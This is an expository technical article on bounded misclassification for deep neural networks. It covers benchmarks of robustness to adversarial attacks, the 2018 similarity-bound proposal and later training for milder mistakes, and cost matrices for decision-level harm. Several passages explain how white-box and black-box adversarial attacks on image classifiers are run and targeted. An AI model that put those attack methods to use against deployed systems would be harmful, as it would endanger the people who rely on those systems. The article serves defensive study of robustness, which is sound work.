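# Bounded misclassification as an operational security criterion for deep neural networks

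## What it means to bound misclassification instead of eliminating it

Bounded misclassification is a security criterion for systems that rely on a neural network to recognise things. The operator accepts that the network will sometimes be wrong, and limits how often it may be wrong or how much harm an error may do. Sengupta, Dudley and colleagues (2018) used the phrase for a limit on harm in *An Investigation of Bounded Misclassification for Operational Security of Deep Neural Networks*. Limits on frequency are more familiar, and the standard benchmarks for networks under attack report only frequencies.

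### Classifiers and the attacks on them

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A deep neural network does this by passing the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic, whose constants (the weights) its developers have fitted to labelled examples. The last layer produces one number per label, such as 0.90 for "school bus" and 0.07 for "cab", and the network outputs the label with the largest number. The numbers add up to one and engineers treat them as probabilities, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that labels scored 0.90 are correct nine times in ten.

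An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network mislabel it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, describe the standard case as a slight alteration to an image that changes the network's label while a person still sees the same picture.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that a test or claim covers, measured by a stated distance. Researchers most often use the L∞ distance, which is the biggest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the picture by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is easy to misjudge how budgets on the two scales compare. An image from CIFAR-10, a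 standard benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the benchmark's L2 budget of 0.5.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. A per-pixel limit does not describe attackers who put stickers on objects or rearrange the scene. Threat models usually divide the attacker's knowledge into white-box and black-box access.

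An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can use them to calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would push the network towards a mistake. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from a random change within the budget, then repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the harmful direction and trims any change that exceeds the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran ten such steps on each training image and forty on each test image for most of their measurements.

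With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Attacks are slower this way but often still work. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers disagree. In each round they generated 22 candidates, scored them using only the classifiers' output probabilities, and shifted the next round towards the better ones. They point out that the same search would work on a commercial service that returns its probabilities.

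### Rate and severity

A working system usually acts on the label its network produces. Sengupta and colleagues describe an autonomous agent as having two layers, a network that produces a label and a decision module that uses the label to choose an action. Their example is a drone that looks for military targets and flies over a yellow school bus. If the network outputs "cab", the decision module still leaves the bus alone, as it would have with the correct label, but if the network outputs "enemy tank", the bus becomes a possible target. A test that only counts wrong labels gives both mistakes the same score.

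An operator can bound both the misclassification rate and the severity of mistakes. The misclassification rate is the share of inputs from a stated source that the network labels wrongly. Severity is how much a mistake harms the decision that depends on the label. A severe error is one whose severity exceeds the operator's limit.

A network can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two networks each label 1,000 photographs of school buses for the drone (the numbers are invented):

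| | Labelled "school bus" | Labelled "cab" | Labelled "tank" | Misclassification rate | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 990 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Network B | 920 | 80 | 0 | 8% | 0 |

Network A has one eighth the error rate of network B, but its errors put ten school buses on the target list. Network B is therefore the safer component for this drone, at least on these photographs. The ranking would reverse on a toll road where cabs pay and school buses do not. There, network B's errors would lead to 80 wrong bills, while a vehicle labeled "tank" would presumably be referred to a human clerk. The labels are the same in both places, so the severity of an error cannot depend on the network alone, but also depends on the decision module and what the system is for.

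The 2018 paper gives a second example, in which a machine reads the handwritten amount on a cheque. An attacker adds a few pen marks to the "1" on a $100 cheque. If the network then reads "9", the bank pays $900 and loses $800. Reading "2" would also be wrong, but the bank would lose only $100.

The error rate still matters when severity is bounded. A bank that loses $100 on every second cheque still has a problem. Most operators will want to limit both, for instance by setting a low limit on the rate of severe errors and a higher limit on the overall error rate.

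### How robust current networks are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker can change them within a set budget. Subtracting it from 100% gives an estimate of worst-case error, the share of images for which some change within the budget causes a mistake. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain the public ranking that most of the field uses. They test networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and lower the reported accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack on a particular network.

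The table gives the top entry in each of their rankings, next to the best accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found for any ordinary network on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Benchmark | Budget | Robust accuracy of the top entry | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary network |
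|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% |

For comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same ranking has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.00%, which means the attack succeeds on every image.

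The top entries owe their robustness mainly to adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and fit the weights to the attacked images. Scores have improved, but progress has slowed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained network published in 2018 scores 44.04%, and the best figure in the 2020 edition of the ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, was 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached the 73.71% in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) quotes a ranking that still has their result in first place, and Bunzel noted in 2026 that the newest network on the leaderboard was two years old. Part of the slowdown may be due to fewer people submitting.

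All these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, since an attack that fails may only have been too weak. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of a modified version of the leading CIFAR-10 network at 78.21% under fifty steps of projected gradient descent. Bunzel lists the same network at 75.28% under AutoAttack, and the current RobustBench table lists it at 73.10%. Neither of these two sources explains the difference between their figures. Because the choice of attack can change the result this much, anyone quoting a robust accuracy should say which attack produced it.

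### Why zero error is not a usable pass mark

The obvious security requirement, that no change within the budget ever causes a mistake, is a poor acceptance test because no network in the table comes close to meeting it. A network that withstands the attack on three images in four fails along with one that withstands it on none, so the test doesn't help the operator choose which to install.

Worst-case error also can't be lower than the error on unaltered images, because any budget allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged. Even the best ordinary networks misclassify 0.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 9% of unaltered ImageNet images.

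Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a further limit by training several hundred combinations of network and data set and fitting curves to the results. They extrapolated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at around 90% however much computation was used. Just reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate as some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Such a long extrapolation should be treated with caution, and a better training method could change the curve, so they also had three people and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. By the study's criteria, 727 of these no longer recognisably showed their original class, and in 39% of the 727 a majority of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Assuming people would have labelled all the other test images correctly,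 average human accuracy on the attacked set is 90.46%.

The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team, but its examples clearly show how the problem arises. At 8/255, an attack on a robust network sometimes makes an image look faintly but convincingly like something else, while the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. To score 100%, a network would have to label an image "horse" where people see another animal. Dropping the 727 images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

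Reducing worst-case error also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. On 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust network makes 632 mistakes, compared with 50 for the best ordinary one. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, though about half of the matches across the whole comparison were approximate. An operator whose system is attacked once a year but used by the public every second may not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

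Even a perfect score would cover only the changes inside the budget. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images designed to make pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to set it against another classifier, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the rate of random guessing. The majority choice of other people matched those same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The researchers picked the images to be hard for the classifiers, so the figures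 don't estimate everyday error, but they do show that robust networks make mistakes on pictures that people find fairly easy.

### The case for a bound and the case against

Most engineering already works with tolerable failure rates. Aircraft regulators, for example, limit how often an engine may fail rather than requiring that it never fail, and they set lower limits for failures that would kill people. Designers add a second engine so that the first can fail without bringing the aircraft down. Bounded misclassification applies the same reasoning to a network, in that engineers decide how much misclassification the rest of the system can tolerate, then require evidence that the network stays within that limit. Unlike a demand for perfection, this requirement can distinguish networks that meet it from those that don't.

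The analogy is flawed because engine parts don't fail selectively on the flights where failure would do the most damage, while an attacker can cause something very like that in a network. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about one in nineteen unaltered pictures, a rate that some applications could tolerate, but under attack it misclassifies all of them. Its error rate on unaltered pictures was accurate but gave no protection against the attack.

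Measuring the rate under attack partly solves this problem. A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the attacks succeeded on 26.29% of the test images, but this is still an average over images the attacker did not choose. An attacker who can choose both the image and the alteration will choose an image on which the attack works, and with white-box access can find one offline before submitting anything. Severity measurements have the same weakness. Network B in the example above never called a bus a tank, but no attacker was trying to cause that error. An attacker with the weights can search specifically for alterations that produce the label "tank", so a record of mild mistakes on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about the mistakes an attacker can cause.

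Supporters of bounds can answer that the claim should account for the attacker's choices. An operator can count only severe errors, count them for the worst change the budget allows, and limit how many inputs a stranger may submit. Sengupta and colleagues also hoped that limiting severity would force attackers to make changes large enough for a person to notice, but their preliminary experiments did not support this under attack. Critics will say that every such claim assumes a description of the attacker that a real attacker need not follow. Someone who repaints a school bus has no reason to stay within eight brightness steps per pixel, so a bound proved for that budget does not cover the repainted bus.

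## The 2018 proposal and later training for milder mistakes

In a paper for a workshop at AAAI-18, a large artificial intelligence conference, Sengupta and colleagues proposed a rule for which wrong labels are acceptable and a way to train a network so that its mistakes fall among those labels. Later researchers have mostly used other training methods, but many ran into the same problem: a network trained to make milder mistakes tends to make more mistakes overall.

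### The similarity bound

The proposal starts from a similarity function, s, which gives each pair of labels a number between 0 and 1. Every label has similarity 1 to itself. Two different labels should score close to 1 if the decision module would respond to both in the same way. The paper's example is a car that stops for a dog or a cat but keeps going for a beer bottle, so "dog" should be more similar to "cat" than to "beer bottle".

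The similarity bound δ is the minimum similarity s(Y, y) that an assigned label Y must have to the true label y. At δ = 0 the rule permits any label, and as δ approaches 1 it permits only labels that are practically interchangeable with y for the decision.

To judge how similar two labels are, Sengupta and colleagues suggest asking crowd workers whether the labels are alike for the decision at hand, or asking domain experts when the decision is complicated, but they worry that this could cost too much. For ImageNet they take the similarities from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a network of meanings. The path similarity of two entries is 1 divided by one more than the number of links between them. A golden retriever scores 0.333 with a Labrador retriever (two links away), 0.111 with a cat (eight links) and 0.0625 with a beer bottle (fifteen). A bound of δ = 0.1 would therefore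 let a network call a golden retriever a cat but not a beer bottle. Closeness in meaning may not reflect how harmful a mistake is, however.

For bank cheques, they use MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and connect the ten digits in a graph. The similarity of two digits is 1 minus the number of steps between them divided by 8, which gives 0.875 for 1 and 2, and 0.125 for 1 and 9. The graph is meant to reflect how much money a misreading costs, so they deliberately ignore that a 1 looks more like a 7 than a 2.

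The stated values don't fit a plain chain from 0 to 9, in which 0 and 9 are nine steps apart and 1 and 9 are eight apart. The formula gives those values only if the distances are eight and seven. Either the graph has a shortcut somewhere between 1 and 9, or the count is off by one. This hardly changes the results, but anyone reusing the formula would first need to know which explanation is correct.

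How strict a given δ is also depends on the similarity function. A δ of 0.6 allows digit misreadings up to three steps away, but it rules out every mistake on WordNet, where two different entries are at least one link apart and so score at most 0.5.

### Where the modified loss has its minimum

A loss is a number that measures how badly a network's output fits the correct answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce its average. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gives to the true label. It falls to zero when that probability reaches 1. Sengupta and colleagues add a similar term for every other label that the bound permits:

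L(x) = −Σⱼ Iδ(s(Yₖ, Yⱼ)) · log oⱼ

Here Yₖ is the true label, oⱼ is the output probability for label Yⱼ, and Iδ equals 1 when the similarity is at least δ and 0 otherwise.

The surrounding text contradicts this formula. One sentence applies the extra terms at similarities below δ, and another limits mistakes to classes with a similarity of at most δ. Following that wording literally would train the drone's network to call a school bus a tank. The formula agrees with the rule s ≥ δ, so the formula is almost certainly the intended version.

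A more serious problem is that the formula gives all permitted labels the same weight. The following calculation of how this affects the best possible output is not in the paper. When weights multiply the −log terms and the outputs must add up to one, the total is lowest when each output equals its weight divided by the sum of the weights. For an image of a "1" with 0, 1 and 2 permitted, all three weights are 1, so the loss is lowest, at about 3.3, when each digit gets 1/3 and the true digit has no advantage over the other two. A network that gave 0.98 to the correct digit and 0.01 to each neighbour would have a loss of about 9.2, so the formula penalises confident correct answers.

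Sengupta and colleagues write that the network will raise each output in proportion to its similarity, so they may have meant the similarities themselves to be the weights. With weights of 1, 0.875 and 0.875, the best outputs are about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The true digit now leads, but only by 4.5 percentage points, and a small change to the image could reverse the order.

Lower values of δ make this worse because more labels share the probability. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives the best output for the true label of a "4". The calculation assumes a plain chain and the paper's division by 8.

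| δ | Permitted labels | True label's output, equal weights | True label's output, similarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

At δ = 0.3, the bound permits all ten digits for an image of a "4", so with equal weights the loss is lowest when the network gives every digit a probability of one tenth, regardless of the image.

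This analysis does not give an exact accuracy, because training rarely reaches the minimum and even a tiny lead over the other labels is enough for the network to predict the true one. One would still expect accuracy to fall, because ordinary cross-entropy keeps widening that lead, while this loss stops doing so early or never starts.

Even a well-weighted loss would not enforce the rule. Training lowers the average loss over the training images, which makes forbidden labels less likely but doesn't guarantee that a new input won't receive one.

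### The 2018 experiments

Sengupta and colleagues trained networks on the digits in three ways. With ordinary cross-entropy, mistakes were spread over many digits and depended partly on which digits look alike, so the network often misclassified 3 as 7 and 6 as 0.

With the modified loss, at δ = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, mistakes shifted towards neighbouring digits. As δ rose, they moved closer to the true digit and accuracy fell slightly. This effect of raising δ is hard to reconcile with the printed loss, in which a higher δ leaves fewer labels competing with the true one. The code may have differed from the formula.

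The third method first trained the network with neighbouring digits also counted as correct, so that an image of a "1" carried the labels 0, 1 and 2, and then retrained it on ordinary labels. On a plain chain, the first stage has the same minimum as the printed loss at δ = 0.8. Mistakes outside the neighbouring digits became much rarer, but accuracy dropped significantly.

They then added random noise to the images. The ordinary network read 40.77% of the noisy digits correctly and the network with the modified loss read 17.5%, while guessing would give about 10%. The second network's mistakes stayed closer to the true digit, but it misread about 82 digits in a hundred instead of 59. A bank using it would therefore lose less money only if its average mistake cost less than 72% as much as the ordinary network's. The paper shows the mistakes as a coloured grid and gives no count by distance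 or cost, so readers can't tell which network a bank should prefer. The paper says that a bound has to come on top of accuracy and not replace it.

Under adversarial noise the order reversed, and the modified network was more accurate, at 13.79% against 1.79% for the ordinary one. A network that always answered "3" would score about 10%, and Sengupta and colleagues don't claim an effective defence. The labels that the modified network gave to attacked images count against the proposal more than its accuracy does. Many of them clustered on 3 and 8, which for many digits lay outside the bound, and Sengupta and colleagues had no good explanation for this. When they added more random noise to the attacked images, accuracy rose a little for the ordinary network and fell for the modified one.

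The paper doesn't name the attack, its budget or the number of steps. It also doesn't say whether the attacker had the weights, whether the attack aimed at a particular digit, or whether each network was attacked separately. If the images were made against the ordinary network and reused, 13.79% would mostly show how well an attack on one network carries over to another. The paper also omits the attacked network's δ, which a reader needs to judge how badly the bound failed. On a plain chain, 8 is a permitted label for every digit from 3 upwards at δ = 0.3, but only for 7, 8 and 9 at δ = 0.8.

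### Training for milder mistakes on ordinary images

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, studied the same problem with larger data sets and no attacker. They arranged the labels in a tree and measured the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest category that contains both the true label and the wrong one. Mistaking one breed of dog for another is therefore less severe than mistaking a dog for a bottle. Well-known ImageNet networks had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but by this measure the remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

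"Making Better Mistakes" tested two changes to the loss. The first, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of a label into a chain of choices, for instance "animal", then "dog" given "animal", then "Labrador" given "dog". Each choice gets its own −log term, with weights that shrink down the tree. With the parameter α at 0.5, each level counts about 61% as much as the level above. Unlike the 2018 loss, this one is still lowest when the network is fully confident in the true label.

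Their second method, soft labels, is closer to the 2018 idea. The training target gives every label some probability, which falls exponentially with distance in the tree at a rate set by a parameter β. The best output equals the target, so β controls how much more probability the true label gets than the others. The printed 2018 loss has no such control. For a "4" on the digit chain, with distances counted in eighths, β = 30 would give the true digit about 95% and β = 5 about 32%.

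The tests used a mid-sized network on tieredImageNet-H, which has 608 classes from ImageNet, and on iNaturalist 2019, which has 1,010 classes in a biological tree. The table shows selected results. Severity is measured in levels of the tree, and a correct label counts as zero in the last column.

| Data set and training | Error rate | Average severity of mistakes | Average severity over all images |
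|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H, ordinary | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| tieredImageNet-H, hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| tieredImageNet-H, soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist, ordinary | 44.04% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist, soft labels, β = 30 | 44.00% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist, soft labels, β = 10 | 55.54% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The gentle setting on iNaturalist made mistakes slightly milder without reducing accuracy. The stronger settings made the average mistake milder, but they caused so many more mistakes that the average severity across all images, including those classified correctly, increased.

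*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) showed why the third column is misleading. That column divides total severity by the number of mistakes, so a network can improve its score by adding mild mistakes to the severe ones it already makes. The tieredImageNet-H figures fit this explanation. Going from ordinary training to α = 0.5 adds 5.66 percentage points of error, and the two averages are consistent with a network that kept all its old mistakes and added new ones with an average severity of about 4.4. When Karthik and colleagues retrained the networks and counted mistakes at each level of severity, they found that the strongly adjusted networks had mostly added milder mistakes, while the number of severe ones hardly changed.

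The small gain without a tradeoff on iNaturalist didn't reappear either. With better image cropping, Karthik and colleagues measured an average severity over all images of 0.96 for ordinary training and 0.976 for soft labels at β = 30.

An operator who wants to limit severe errors should measure the share of all inputs that produce them, because the average severity of a mistake can fall while that share stays the same.

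Soft labels also make the output probabilities less reliable. On tieredImageNet-H, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 1.61% with ordinary training and 57.16% with soft labels at β = 4. A standard rescaling of the outputs reduced the second figure to 11.12%. The larger gap is unsurprising, because soft labels train the network to spread probability across classes, but it is a problem for any decision module that uses the probabilities.

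Karthik and colleagues prefer to keep the training unchanged and change how the system picks its label. They take a cost matrix, a table giving the harm of labelling each true class as each other class, and choose the label with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a network gives 1/3 each to 0, 1 and 2, as the 2018 loss encourages it to do for an image of a "1", and the cost of a mistake is the difference between the true digit and the label. Answering 0 or 2 has an expected cost of 1, while answering 1 has an expected cost of 2/3, so the rule picks the correct digit even though the three outputs are tied.

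The rule changes less on real networks. Karthik and colleagues prove that if costs come from a tree and one label has more than half the probability, the rule picks that label. Their networks were usually that confident, so the rule reduced severity over all images only marginally, although it greatly improved the order of the second and later guesses. With tree costs, the rule would also keep a wrong label if an attack pushed its probability above one half. Costs that don't come from a tree could still change the choice, for example if a missed pedestrian counts as a hundred times worse than a false alarm.

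Bertinetto and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the tree at random and trained new networks. Their mistakes, measured on the shuffled tree, were much more severe. Networks more easily confuse things that look alike, and a tree that ignores appearance can rate those mistakes as severe. The 2018 digit graph also ignores appearance, since it puts 1 next to 2 and far from 7. An operator who ranks mistakes by something other than appearance should therefore expect a harder trade-off than the iNaturalist figures suggest.

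### Recent work on severity

Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, found a weakness in another often-reported measure, the average distance of a network's first twenty guesses from the true label, which ignores the order of the guesses. On CIFAR-100, the best and worst possible orderings both score 2.06. Sani and Anand propose a score that depends on the order, along with a network design that gives every category in the tree its own direction in the space of image features. A label's region contains the directions of the label and of all the categories above it, so labels that share categories lie close together. The design guarantees that the predicted categories are consistent across levels (an image can't be a "dog" on one level and a "vehicle" on the next), though they may all be wrong. They report the best results on severity measures across four data sets, with higher accuracy than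 competing methods on three.

*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) covers CLIP, a network that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The researchers had a language model write descriptions that contrast each class with related ones, for instance a northern fulmar with the much larger albatross. They counted mistakes at more than half the maximum severity, which avoids the problem with averages. Their descriptions led to fewer of these mistakes than competing methods on four of five data sets. On the fifth, one competing method led to slightly fewer.

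The cleanest improvement comes from *H²EDL* (2026), in which the choice of a broad category limits the choice of narrower labels. On photographs of aircraft, 46.2% of its mistakes named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training. The two methods had indistinguishable accuracy on the exact aircraft model, so the higher share can't be explained by extra mild mistakes. The improvement is modest, since more than half of the mistakes still named the wrong manufacturer.

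### Milder mistakes under attack

All the figures since the 2018 experiments are for ordinary images. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) studied the severity of mistakes that someone causes on purpose. They grouped labels into superclasses, such as the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and treated a mistake as serious if it crossed from one superclass to another. These are the severe errors for an operator who sets the limit at the superclass boundary.

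The first attack accepted any wrong label and had a budget of 8/255. Under this attack, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network mislabelled every image, but 79.73% of the labels were still in the right superclass. An adversarially trained network mislabelled 52.35% of the images and put 87.40% of all images in the right superclass. Severe errors, which cross between superclasses, therefore fell from about 20% of images to about 13%, mostly because there were fewer errors altogether. The share of errors that were severe rose slightly, from 20% to about 24%.

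Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) seem at first to report a stronger result in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. They removed the non-linear parts of trained networks, which leaves one list of weights per label, and compared the lists. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the lists for different animals closely resembled one another, as did those for different vehicles, while the lists for animals and vehicles were nearly opposite. Ordinary networks didn't show this clustering clearly. Attacks followed the same division. They could fairly easily get one animal classified as another, but their success rate between animals and vehicles could fall to almost zero.

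The studies are compatible because Bai and colleagues report success rates for single pairs of labels, such as truck to frog, and small rates for many pairs can add up. The figures from Ma and colleagues show that ordinary networks also tend to err within a superclass, presumably because classes such as cats and dogs look alike regardless of training. Adversarial training makes it harder to force an image into a different superclass.

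Ma and colleagues built a second attack that tries every label outside the true superclass in turn until one works. Against the ordinary network, it got every image classified outside its true superclass. Against the adversarially trained network, it failed on 72.00% of images, so targeting severe errors raised their rate from about 13% to 28%.

Bai and colleagues used the clustering in training by adding a penalty that draws together the outputs for labels in the same superclass. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best point in training, and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.20% to 85.43%. They also tested networks on kinds of object missing from the training data, such as a new species of fish for a network that had learned other fish. Sengupta and colleagues had raised this case, hoping that a network that had never seen a kangaroo would call it a rabbit rather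 than a bottle. With one common architecture, the ordinary network chose the right superclass for 80.75% of such images, the adversarially trained one for 82.50%, and the one trained with the penalty for 84.75%.

Ma and colleagues tried a different design, called HAR, in which one network predicts the superclass and a separate network for each superclass predicts the label within it. The system then multiplies their probabilities. They trained every network adversarially, using either the standard method or TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy. The table gives the share of images on which the attack across superclasses failed, followed by accuracy on unaltered images.

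| Data set and training | Attack failed, single network | Attack failed, HAR | Clean accuracy, single network | Clean accuracy, HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 72.00% | 79.52% | 84.31% | 79.80% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.76% | 81.23% | 79.70% | 77.78% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes, standard | 42.20% | 52.32% | 61.96% | 57.48% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 classes, TRADES | 48.04% | 58.96% | 59.28% | 55.44% |
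| CIFAR-100, standard | 24.00% | 24.40% | 58.62% | 48.53% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.80% | 28.90% | 57.12% | 46.62% |

The gains on the 25-class subset are large. On the full CIFAR-100, the differences are only four images and one image out of the 1,000 on which Ma and colleagues ran this attack, though they call the improvement significant. HAR also needs 21 networks and loses about ten points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, switching a single network from standard adversarial training to TRADES helped about as much as switching to HAR.

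Their last experiment bears most directly on the 2018 idea of building severity into the loss. They adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network with a cross-entropy term for the superclass added to the usual loss. Under the attack that accepts any wrong label, this network put 87.4% of images in the right superclass, compared with 84.11% for the same network trained with the usual loss. When the attack tried every label outside the superclass, the network withstood it on only 22.34% of images, compared with 77.44% with the usual loss, so the first test alone would have favored the less robust network.

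The problem has since turned up in larger systems. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained on individual labels, and found them vulnerable to attacks aimed at the superclass. Bai and colleagues reported near-zero rates, but for broader groups. In CIFAR-10 an attack has to turn a vehicle into an animal, while many of the ImageNet superclasses here are narrow, such as "equine" for horses and zebras, so an image needs to change much less to leave one.

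Dong and colleagues respond by attacking several levels of the tree at once during training, with the most weight on individual labels and less on each broader level. They report better results than earlier methods on 15 data sets. However, their training attack maximises a combined loss over labels and superclasses, as did the attack used to train the network that fell to 22.34%. An operator considering this method should look for results under an attack that tries each forbidden label separately. Some researchers train networks for which they can prove that no small change to a given image causes a severe error, but none of the methods described here offers such a proof.

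## Deciding which mistakes are harmful

Training a network to make milder mistakes requires someone to choose which mistakes are severe. Most researchers have based that choice on a word hierarchy or on the superclasses that came with a data set. An operator can instead base it on what the system does with each label. The operator lists the decisions the system can take and the labels that lead to each one, treats labels that lead to the same decision as interchangeable, and assigns a severity to each confusion between labels that lead to different decisions.

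### From labels to decisions

In an invented example, a car's network gives one of five labels to whatever is in the lane ahead. The car stops for a pedestrian or a fallen branch, slows down and follows a cyclist, and keeps its speed for a plastic bag or a clear road. "Pedestrian" and "fallen branch" are decision-equivalent, because the car does the same thing for both, and so are "plastic bag" and "clear road".

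With five labels, there are 20 possible confusions. Four of them swap decision-equivalent labels, so they don't change what the car does. The other 16 need only ten harm values, because the harm depends on what is really there and what the car does. For example, labelling a pedestrian "plastic bag" is as harmful as labelling a pedestrian "clear road".

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses the same idea to calculate how often a car will obey its safety rules. The car's network labels what is on the pavement "pedestrian", "object" or "empty". The car must stop at a certain point if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true class that receives each label. For each possible move,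 it adds up the shares of the labels that would lead the controller to make that move. If the network labels 6% of pedestrians "object" and 3% "empty", and the controller drives on in both cases, the car drives on for 9% of pedestrians.

They do this sum separately for each position and speed of the car. Far from the stopping point, all three labels may lead to the same move, but just before it they don't. Two labels are therefore safe to merge only if they lead to the same decision in every state the system can reach.

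Merging labels can relax a requirement considerably. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which covers networks that both locate and classify objects, argues that safety assessments often put too much weight on the exact class. A system that has located an object with confidence can keep working in a degraded mode with little information about what the object is.

### Pricing the remaining confusions

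The next table prices the car's decisions. The unit is arbitrary, and only the ratios matter.

| What is really there | Stop | Slow and follow | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Fallen branch | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Cyclist | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Plastic bag | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear road | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Stopping on a clear road can be harmful because the car behind may not stop in time. The operator builds the full cost matrix, which has one column per label, by copying each decision's column for every label that leads to that decision. Some methods of proving bounds take such a matrix as input.

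If the operator sets the severity limit at 50, seven of the 20 confusions are severe errors. The network must not mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, a bag or a clear road, and must not mistake a branch or a cyclist for a bag or a clear road.

The operator could also calculate the average harm, but that can mislead. Suppose the network reports a clear road for one pedestrian in 1,000, and a pedestrian on one clear road in 1,000. If clear roads are 200 times as common as pedestrians, there will be about 200 needless stops for each missed pedestrian. If each stop counts as 10 units of harm and a missed pedestrian as 1,000, the stops add up to 2,000, so an engineer who only wanted to reduce the average would work on them first. The average also depends on how often each confusion usually occurs, which an attacker can change. A limit on severe errors prevents frequent minor errors from outweighing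 them, and also accounts for attacks if the test includes them.

Penalizing needless stops is still worthwhile. Badithela and colleagues note that designers of safety-critical systems usually aim for high recall (here, detecting as many pedestrians as possible), but that this isn't always the best way to satisfy all the rules. A network that labels everything "pedestrian" has perfect recall, but it would make the car stop everywhere.

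### Where the prices come from

A word hierarchy is the easiest source of severity scores. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022), for example, measures severity by the average WordNet path similarity between the wrong label and the true one. These scores are reproducible and cover every pair of labels in the hierarchy, but they are the same for every system, regardless of how it uses the labels.

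People can take the purpose into account if someone tells them what it is. For *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020), Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, two of whom had worked on the 2018 proposal, surveyed 50 crowd workers about the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each worker saw sample images of a class and rated, from 0 to 4, how reasonable it would be to mistake that class for each of the others. The task took about ten minutes and paid $2, so the whole matrix of ratings cost about $100 in wages. For comparison, they used an existing set of 511,400 labels that 2,571 people had given to individual images.

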